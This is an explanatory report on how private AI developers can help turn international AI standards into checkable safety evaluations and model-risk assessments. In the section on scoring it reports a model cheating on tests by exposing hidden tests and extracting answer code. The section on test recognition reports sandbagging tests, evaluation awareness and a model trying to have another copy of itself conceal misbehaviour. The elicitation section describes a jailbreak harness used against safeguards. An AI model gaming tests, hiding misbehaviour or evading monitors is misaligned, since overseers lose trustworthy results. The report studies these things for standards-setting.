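# How private AI developers help put international AI standards into practice: safety evaluations and model-risk assessments

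## What AI standards are and what developers can contribute

International standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set common requirements, methods or definitions for organisations that build or use AI systems. An organisation that follows them has to test its systems and manage the risks, but the standards seldom specify which tests to run, which results are good enough or what evidence to keep. Recent voluntary agreements by governments and companies leave much the same details unspecified.

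A small number of private companies hold much of the missing knowledge. They build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. They run safety evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's potentially harmful capabilities and tendencies, and of what safeguards can prevent. They write model-risk assessments, documented judgements of how likely and how severe the harms from a model are, given its safeguards. They also operate those safeguards day to day, so they are often the first to learn which ones fail. A standards committee could use all of this knowledge, but the same companies will be subject to the resulting rules, which gives them a reason to prefer lenient rules or ones that fit their existing methods.

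### Standards and the bodies that make them

HZN, Croatia's national standards body, gives the usual definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. How a document is adopted matters as much as what it contains. An early glossary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1976) defined a technical specification as a document that lays down the characteristics of a product or service, such as its performance or safety, and that may include test methods. To count as a standard, the document also had to be publicly available, have the general approval of all affected interests, and be approved by a recognised body.

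Today "specification" usually means a detailed technical document, often from an industry consortium, on how to meet or check a requirement. The consortium's members can settle its text among themselves. In ISO's *International standards and "private standards"* (2010), the organisation accepted that private standards can be perfectly valid for their purpose, while noting that they do not follow the disciplines of formal standardisation. (ISO has an obvious stake in that distinction, though the distinction is real.)

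Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product or process meets a standard. The maker, a customer or an outside certification body can carry it out, and the value of the result depends a good deal on who does it.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work together on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) describes its subcommittee SC 42 as the focal point for AI standards in both organisations, with work on data, trustworthiness and applications. SC 42 was set up in 2017, according to ISO, and the American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat. National standards bodies vote on the drafts. Nearly thirty outside organisations have liaison status, among them the European Commission, the engineers' association IEEE, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons and Consumers International.

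National and European bodies then often adopt the international text unchanged. Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) are both identical to the international standard on AI management systems. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) is the British edition of the international guidance on AI risk, adopted through the European edition. Anything the international text leaves unspecified therefore remains unspecified in these national editions.

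Standards also differ in what they cover. A management standard covers how an organisation assigns responsibility, which procedures its staff follow, and how its managers find and correct mistakes. A risk standard covers one part of this, how the organisation finds and handles hazards. A testing standard sets a method of measurement, so that two laboratories examining the same system can compare their results, while a product standard sets properties that the system itself must have. A company can hold a valid certificate for its management system and still release a dangerous model, because the certifier has examined the company's procedures and may never have examined the model.

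Detailed technical standards exist for AI systems with narrow uses. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists one that sets test protocols and evidence thresholds for AI-driven medical software, and another that specifies data formats and control points for machine learning in 5G networks. A frontier model has many uses, so it is much harder to decide what a comparable standard should contain.

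### From "assess and treat risks" to something checkable

Three ISO and IEC documents come up most often in discussions of AI risk:

- ISO 31000, as ISO (2018) describes it, gives any organisation guidelines for identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating, monitoring and communicating its risks.
- ISO/IEC 23894, in the summary by IEC (2023), gives guidance to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI on managing the risks specific to it and on building that work into their ordinary activities.
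- ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, which ISO defines as the connected elements of an organisation that establish its policies, objectives and processes for responsible AI.

ISO 31000 gives guidance, and ISO states that it cannot be used for certification. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements, so organizations can be certified against it, and a companion document, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of the auditors. All three are deliberately general so that a hospital, a bank and an AI laboratory can each apply them, which means they cannot go into much detail about any one type of organization.

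The instruction "assess and treat risks" is a fair summary of what the three have in common. To follow it, a developer about to release a new model must first choose a harm to assess. If it chooses help with biological weapons, it must also decide whose use of the model it is worried about, because a science graduate trying to make a known agent needs different help from a state laboratory designing a new one. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, treats these as two separate levels in its own policy.

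The developer could then put written biology questions to the model and compare its answers with those of experts. It could also run an uplift trial, in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help. METR, a research organisation that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, records in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that Anthropic tested one of its models with uplift trials, a public benchmark and a test of how far the model could automate steps in acquiring a pathogen. A model may do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. The result also depends on elicitation, the testers' use of prompts, tools, fine-tuning and time to bring out the model's full ability.

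The developer then needs a threshold for how much help is too much, and a baseline to compare it with. OpenAI's policy uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, whereas Google DeepMind's refers to a world without generative AI. Someone must also decide what record to keep, from full transcripts to a one-line result, and who may read it. Finally, the developer has to name the person or body that makes the decision and settle whether a commercial executive can overrule the people who ran the test.

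Until the developer has settled all of these points, an outside checker can confirm little more than that the developer has a process for managing risk. Two developers could follow the same instruction in good faith and reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Formal standards bodies are also slow to supply the details. ITU says a standard usually takes 18 to 36 months to go from proposal to publication.

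### Frontier safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments

In 2023, developers began to publish their own frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards and decisions. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards or a halt. METR introduced the idea for these frameworks that year, and Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework before the end of the year.

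The practice spread through an international agreement. On 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

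In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in full in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and not to develop or deploy a model if mitigations could not keep the remaining risk below those thresholds. They promised to contribute to international standards and to take account of them.

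This wording is stronger than anything in the general risk standards, but most of the questions from the biological example remain. The signatories choose their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and use outside evaluations "as appropriate". They may withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. One firm requirement is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but the text gives no method for doing so.

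In FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments*, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected the commitments to speed up the creation of shared standards. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also welcomed them but thought other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

By December 2025, ten months after the French summit, four more companies had joined, and METR counted twelve published frameworks. Six of the original 16 signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on METR's list. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, eight included conditions for halting development, and seven stated an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. All twelve had some provision for accountability.

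Even a complete framework covers a narrower range of risks than a management standard. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), frameworks are most valuable for risks that could cause severe, large-scale harm and that a frontier model increases beyond what existing tools allow. Most frameworks therefore concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. A few cover other risks too, such as NVIDIA's, which also lists unlawful discrimination.

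### Who else is involved, and why developers are hard to replace

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit. Its stated core mandates include research, information sharing and support for standards development. In mid-2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. ISO does not list the Forum as a liaison organisation for SC 42, so its reports have no formal standing there, although member companies can send staff through national delegations.

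Governments have created public bodies, generally called safety institutes, to test advanced AI. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the government's measurement and standards agency. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate through a network founded in November 2024. In December 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, an announcement by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT. The network's members share knowledge about how to measure what AI systems can do. It is a forum for governments and does not issue formal standards like ISO's.

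All of these bodies need the developers' cooperation. Before release, only the developer has the model. It usually has the only copy without safeguards, which testers need to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. It also has records of how customers use earlier models, and it employs many of the people who know how to get the most out of a system in a test. Four major developers agreed in November 2023 to let the British institute test models before deployment, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the access they had promised.

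The organisations best placed to say what a good test looks like are also the ones a strict test would delay. Even without bad faith, a company's engineers will naturally recommend the method they know, at a threshold they think they can meet, and outsiders with less access may struggle to show that a better method exists. The cost of taking part in standards committees adds to the imbalance. ITU reports that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries cannot afford to take part fully, and that the staff of large technology companies have disproportionate influence over the results.

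### Model risk in banking

The term "model risk" comes from bank supervisors, who dealt with a version of this problem before frontier models existed. The US Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued with another regulator, defines a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, for example of the losses on a portfolio of loans. Model risk is the potential for harm when people act on estimates that are wrong or misused. The guidance was mainly about harm to the bank itself, through financial loss, poor decisions or damage to its reputation. The term has a wider meaning for frontier models, since much of the possible harm would fall on people who have no connection with the developer.

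The supervisors' main remedy was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. It depends on their incentives, competence and influence. Staff who validated a model were generally to have no responsibility for developing or using it, and no stake in whether it passed. The Federal Reserve accepted that developers and users might be best placed to do some of the validation work, but it required an independent party to review that work critically and carry out further checks.

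US regulators loosened this in April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and still calls for reviewers who are independent enough to stay objective. But the quality of validation now depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff, and supervisors will not criticise banks merely for departing from the guidance. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, notes in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy), and that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use them.

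Banks can also compare their models' forecasts with what later happened, and for loans or market prices the outcomes arrive steadily. A developer that judges its model unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon has no comparable run of outcomes to check that judgment against. The Frontier Model Forum draws a similar contrast with nuclear engineering, where risk estimates often rest on historical rates of component failure. It describes estimates for frontier AI as more qualitative and, where they contain numbers, often dependent on expert opinion. The case for a frontier model's safety therefore rests heavily on tests made in advance.

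## Safety evaluations that others can check and compare

A test made before release is useful to a regulator or a standards committee only if people outside the company can tell what it measured, and at present they usually can't. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the settings needed to rerun each test, such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At least one such setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, metric and benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks with its own scoring method). On 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both developers and outsiders had published results, the developers gave none of the basic settings, while the outsiders gave 16.6% of them on average.

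The collection covers AI benchmarks of every kind, so it shows general habits in the field more than habits in safety testing. The general habits still matter here because a safety evaluation usually involves more choices than an ordinary benchmark. The developer has to settle several things, each of which can change the result: the threat model, the tasks, the elicitation, the harness (the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, limits and scoring), the scoring rules, the number of runs and the comparison with a threshold.

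### Threat models and tasks

An evaluation starts with a threat model, which sets out who might cause harm, how they would do it and what currently stops them. The Frontier Model Forum's report on its member companies' practices, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), describes three common ways to turn a threat model into a test.

In a relative capability assessment, the developer compares the new model with one it has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer infers that it adds no biological risk. This takes little effort, but any mistake in the earlier judgment carries over to the new assessment, so an outsider also needs to see the evidence for the older model.

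In a bottleneck assessment, experts name a step that stops most would-be attackers, and the developer tests whether the model can get people past it. For a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, that step might be practical laboratory work. The test's value depends on the experts' choice of step. The Forum notes that a model could fail a test on devising new biological threats and still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. An outsider therefore needs to know why the developer picked that step and which others it considered.

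In a threat simulation of misuse by novices, the developer runs an uplift trial in which novices attempt a safe imitation of the main steps in an attack. The Forum regards this as the most direct measure of risk widely available. The trial still differs from a real attack because the organisers supply a laboratory and a clear goal, which a real attacker might lack. These trials may also be too expensive to run for every model. Readers of the results need to know who the novices were, how many took part and what the control group could use.

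Once the threat model is settled, the developer chooses tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It is a researchers' proposal, not a standard in ISO's sense, though McCaslin and colleagues call it a standard. Under STREAM, a developer states which capability and threat the test addresses, the number and type of questions, who wrote the grading rules and how those rules were checked. The developer also gives an example question with an answer.

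Small differences between versions of a test can change how models compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test that OpenAI gave to its o3 model in a version where the model picks one correct answer. On this version, o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had named the version it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so it is hard to blame OpenAI for the choice. But a reader who saw only the first pair of scores would have thought o3 was no better than o1.

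### Elicitation and the harness

Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, so a low score may mean that the model could not answer or that it refused to. Even attackers with few resources can get round these refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's good practices for elicitation therefore include testing separate models with fewer restrictions, perhaps with extra training in the dangerous subject. How much effort developers should put into elicitation depends on the attacker in the threat model. Elicitation techniques also improve after a model's release, often quickly, so the Forum suggests that developers leave a margin for this or treat a result as valid only for a limited time.

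To repeat a test, an outsider needs the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, the prompts, the tools, any extra training, and the limits on time and computing. This is a lot to write down, and some of it may be commercially valuable.

The harness matters most when a model works as an agent over many steps. It can keep notes for the model, condense old material when the record gets too long, or retry failed actions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which does better on the company's cyber ranges (simulated networks for testing attacks) when the harness condenses earlier material as the session grows. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would underestimate the model.

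ARC-AGI-3 is a set of test environments, all of which humans can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports two scores for the model from the same day. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on a second harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage the material the model has in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the one to compare with other models. If a rule had set a threshold at 90%, the model would have crossed it on the second harness but not on the standard one.

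The token budget similarly affects results. When UK AISI raised the limit on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit tested. OpenAI advises evaluators to describe such a score as performance under one harness and one budget, not as the most the model can do. It also advises them to consider the expected cost of each success, since an attacker who can afford fifty attempts may not mind failing at most of them.

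OpenAI's broader advice is to decide what the test is supposed to show and then choose a harness to suit:

- To show what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together.
- To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and fix the harness, or a small set of harnesses, beforehand.
- To show that safeguards hold, they should mount the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary they have in mind.

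For the last of these, OpenAI cites UK AISI's test of GPT-5.5. The institute's experts found a jailbreak, a pattern of prompts that gets around the safeguards, and built a harness that automatically reused it on each turn. The harness drew out forbidden material across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about those safeguards.

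This advice is sound, but it leaves standards writers with a trade-off. Testing two models with a shared harness makes their results comparable but may understate what both can do, while using the best harness for each makes the comparison less fair. Anyone writing a standard for frontier models would have to require both results, or specify one and accept its drawback.

In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models through Codex, its coding agent, and suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. Testing OpenAI's models through Codex makes sense because customers are likely to use them that way. But a harness that OpenAI developed may suit its own models better than other companies' models, and a standards committee should want evidence on this before adopting such a harness for comparisons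 between companies.

### Scoring and faulty tests

Scoring an evaluation can require judgment, as METR (2026) found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same kind of harness. In one task it put code into its interim submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

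METR usually counts attempts like these as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If METR discards the attempts instead, the estimate rises to 71 hours, but several of the informative long tasks then have no data and the interval widens to between 13 and 11,400 hours. If METR counts them as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work.

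There is no obviously correct way to score a task on which a model cheats. A failing mark understates the model's ability if it could also have solved the task honestly, while a passing mark credits it for a skill the tester didn't mean to measure. OpenAI cites an earlier METR evaluation, of GPT-5.4, in which the first estimate was roughly 13 hours and human review of the cheating reduced it to about 6. Under a standard with a ten-hour threshold, the result would have depended entirely on the scoring rule. An outsider therefore needs to know how the tester defined cheating, how they looked for it and how many results changed. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so the record should include those too.

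Estimates also change when the tasks change. After METR (2026) switched to a new version of its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed. A threshold in hours therefore means little unless the standard also names the suite version.

Tests can themselves contain errors. Developers long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, to measure coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 of the problems that models often failed, which The Decoder covered in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the full set, had faulty test cases that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in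 training, which would push scores up. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, is part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of hard mathematics problems.

Neither of these is a safety test, and both received unusually close scrutiny. In a safety evaluation, marking correct answers as wrong can make a dangerous model look harmless, and few people can notice the error if the developer wrote the question and keeps it private.

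### How many runs, and against what threshold

A model rarely performs the same way twice, so testers repeat a task and report how often the model succeeds. On a simulated UK AISI network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, one model finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10. If a standard required stronger safeguards for any model that finishes the attack at least half the time, only the second model would need them based on the raw figures.

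Ten runs are too few to support that distinction. The observed share is only an estimate of the model's underlying success rate, and a confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Wilson's method suits small numbers of runs. If p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

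| Runs finished | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 10.8% to 60.3% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31.3% to 83.2% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21.9% to 39.6% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50.2% to 69.1% |

Both ten-run intervals contain 50%, so the tester cannot say confidently whether either model's success rate is above or below it. The runs also don't clearly show that the models differ. If both had the same underlying success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about a quarter of the time.

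After n runs, a Wilson interval excludes 50% if the observed share is more than 0.98/√n away from it. This takes 25 runs at a share of 30% and 97 at 60%, because 60% is closer to 50%. These figures assume that the shares stay as they were in the first ten runs, which they may not. If the true rates are 30% and 60%, a tester needs about 47 runs of the first model and 194 of the second to have an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes 50%.

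That many runs may cost too much when each one can use up to 100 million tokens. A standard could instead require the developer to have stronger safeguards unless the top of the interval was below 50%. After ten runs, both models in the example would need them, and the developer of the weaker one could pay for more runs if it thought the result unfair. Testers could also record how many of the 32 steps the model completed, which gives more information per run than a pass or fail. Neither change would show how the model would do on a different network, because all the runs take place on one network and the interval accounts only for chance variation between them.

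The same problem affects tests made of questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, ISED, calls for confidence intervals in almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may be no better. Reuel and colleagues also looked at 181 cases in which more than one organisation had published a score for the same model, benchmark and metric, and in 51.9% of them the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of those gaps will come from different harnesses or prompts, but others could be chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error. Such comparisons are rarely possible, because only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.

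Readers also need a point of comparison to interpret a score. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with other Gemini models on its chemical and biological tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model scored higher on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favours the model. Expert scores matter because the Frontier Model Forum treats expert performance as a natural threshold for ruling out risk. If a novice with the model's help still does much worse than an expert on the key tasks, developers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. Deciding what higher scores imply is part of risk assessment.

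Under STREAM, a developer should also say which results would count as evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it wrote these criteria down before the test. A developer that chooses its threshold after seeing the score can nearly always find one that the model meets.

### What developers publish and what they hold back

When developers publish this information, they mostly do so in system cards, the reports on tests, risks and safeguards released with a new model. Reed and colleagues scored three cards from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. STREAM has 28 questions, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Counting each set of alternatives once gives 23 criteria. For 16 of these criteria, at least one test in the three cards met the criterion fully or partly.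 For 8, at least one test met it fully.

This makes the industry look better than any one company does. The o3 card met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The Opus 4 card met no more than 11 of 23 on any test, and the Gemini card no more than 5 of 19. The cards also had different gaps, so each company could have improved its card by copying what the others did. On the virology test, for example, Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies to give confidence intervals and the only one to leave out human scores.

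None of the three cards met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked, among other things, example questions, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but published none of them, so readers cannot tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure.

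The count covers a small sample of three cards, and Reed and colleagues deliberately chose companies that already published a lot. Other companies had released too little for a useful comparison, or no card at all for their main models. The scoring took some judgment, though the researchers sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. Their impression is that cards have become more detailed over time. STREAM scores reflect only the description of a test, so a developer could score well by describing a poor test in full.

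Developers have some good reasons to withhold details. A full account of a biological test could help an attacker, and published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which ruins the test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts the information by audience. The public should generally get the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings, the limitations and, if safe to publish, an example task. Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers should also get the full threat model, the detailed methods and the enhancements testers made to the model. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private test sets should go only to the few people who need them to make decisions.

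Enhancements are a large part of elicitation, and outsiders cannot repeat the test without knowing them. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted those details in the public tier, but there was not enough agreement to put them there. It suggests that developers could at least publish the hours they spent or their general approach. Some experts also argued for more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. That seems right, since this claim lets a developer release a model with weaker safeguards.

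To get round the problem, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave sensitive details out of its public card and give them to an independent body, such as a safety institute, which then states in the card what it has checked. In its guidance, part of a series by members of the international network of government testing bodies, ISED similarly distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and the developer should see. It also says that evaluators should disclose any relationship with the developer. It warns that they may have to withhold a large proportion of a test set to prevent contamination, because developers can use released questions to generate more training data of the same type.

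OpenAI proposes a disclosure list for future standards that would cover much of what others need to check an evaluation: the claim, the content of the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for distorted results. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* presents this kind of disclosure as groundwork for standards. But the list in the playbook is subject to "any security or confidentiality concerns", and OpenAI does not specify who decides whether a concern is justified. If the developer decides, it can withhold details that are merely inconvenient. A standard could close this gap by requiring the developer to list what it has withheld and to name the outside body that has seen it.

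### When a model recognises the test

All of these disclosures rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness puts that assumption in doubt, because a model that recognises it is being tested may change its behaviour. It might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which testers call sandbagging, or behave well on a test of its conduct and badly once it is in use.

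OpenAI reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Apollo designed the test to indicate to the model that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two question-and-answer versions of the test and 99.6% on another task. Apollo also read the model's reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate steps. It found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised an alignment test in 52% of the samples from the sandbagging condition, compared with none in the versions without that setup.

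These results are mildly reassuring about GPT-5.5 but less reassuring about testing in general. The scores show little sign that the model held back. But in 52% of the samples it seems to have recognised what sort of test it was taking, so its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it would behave when it saw no sign of a test. The scenario contained unusually strong hints, so this figure does not show how often the same thing happens in ordinary evaluations.

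METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. This visibility suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse, helped by the company's decision not to train the model on how its reasoning looks. METR might worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

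This creates a problem for any standard that relies on tests. When every laboratory uses the same fixed test, results are easier to compare, but models can probably also recognise the test more easily, especially if their training data includes descriptions of it. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars as a warning about companies' safety claims. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but an AI model's test results could mislead a regulator in much the same way without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it.

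A standard could require developers to keep some tests private and change them regularly, to run tests with and without signs that they are tests, and to report how often the model seemed to notice it was being tested. To judge this, evaluators would need access to the model's reasoning traces, which METR and Apollo have had in OpenAI's evaluations since GPT-5. The traces would also have to reflect the model's reasoning accurately. METR thinks a traditional test before release cannot establish whether a model has merely become better at evading its monitors, and that finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

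## From test results to a judgement of risk

A test result shows what a model did under particular conditions. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also has to estimate who might misuse it, how often they would succeed, how much harm they would do and how well the safeguards would work. International risk standards set out a general procedure for such estimates, but the companies' frameworks leave out parts of it.

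### The steps from a test to a decision

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and several safety standards with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. The standards and the frameworks cover roughly the same steps under different names.

| Step | Term in ISO 31000 | Usual practice in company frameworks |
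|---|---|---|
| Decide how much risk is acceptable | Risk criteria | Capability thresholds, mostly described in words |
| Find the possible harms | Risk identification | A fixed list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Work out how each harm could happen, how likely it is and how severe | Risk analysis | Mainly model evaluations, with some threat modelling |
| Compare the result with the limit | Risk evaluation | A comparison of the model's abilities with the thresholds |
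| Reduce the risk and judge what remains | Risk treatment | Safeguards linked to thresholds; some companies assess residual risk |
| Keep a record and get approval | Recording and reporting | A named officer or group decides, usually with senior review |

Suppose a developer finds that its model can coach novices through some of the laboratory work for a known pathogen. To get from this capability to a judgement of risk, the developer has to work out who would use the help, which other obstacles they would face, how often they would succeed and how many people they would harm. It then compares the estimated risk with the limit it has set. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards, such as a filter on biological questions, and repeats the analysis to estimate the remaining risk, called the residual risk. Someone with the authority to decide then accepts that risk or refuses the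 release.

AI companies usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of a model, which ISO treats as part of risk analysis. ISO uses "risk evaluation" for the later step of comparing the risk with the limit.

ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers safety in standards generally, calls for that comparison before and after safeguards are added. This keeps the choice of safeguards separate from the decision to release. Microsoft's framework does something similar, but Ziosi and colleagues found the practice uncommon.

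The standards also make top management accountable for managing risk, while a separate body oversees how it does so. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether certain measures were sufficient, and shared their plans with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a Safety Advisory Group evaluates models and reports to the company's leaders and to a committee of the board. Outsiders can therefore often find out who made a decision, but rarely what information those people had or how they compared it with the threshold.

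### What company frameworks add and leave out

Some measures in the frameworks would be useful additions to the standards. Microsoft looks first for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them, which avoids a full uplift trial on every model. Google DeepMind tests models with the kind of tools that later users are likely to attach. Other frameworks include channels for reporting incidents, testing by outside organisations, filters against misuse and staged release. Ziosi and colleagues found few of these measures in the general risk standards.

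The frameworks are weaker on finding risks. A company that follows ISO 31000 has to look for anything that could reasonably go wrong, including harm to particular groups, and to note the limits of its knowledge. The AI companies mostly start with a list of catastrophic risks. Several mention red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they often don't make clear whether they use it to discover new risks or to test the safeguards against known ones.

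A larger gap is that the frameworks seldom explain how a test score translates into a likelihood or severity of harm, or how the company combines several kinds of evidence. They also give little justification for their thresholds. Anthropic, one of the more open companies on this point, explained that it had loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories.

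Definitions of risk also conflict. ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", while the medical-device standard ISO 14971 combines the probability of harm with its severity. OpenAI's framework explicitly uses marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and other companies seem to do the same without saying so. The standards also set limits on risk, whereas most company thresholds mark a level of capability. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one runs behind filters and anyone can download the other, so a standards committee could not simply copy a capability threshold into a risk standard.

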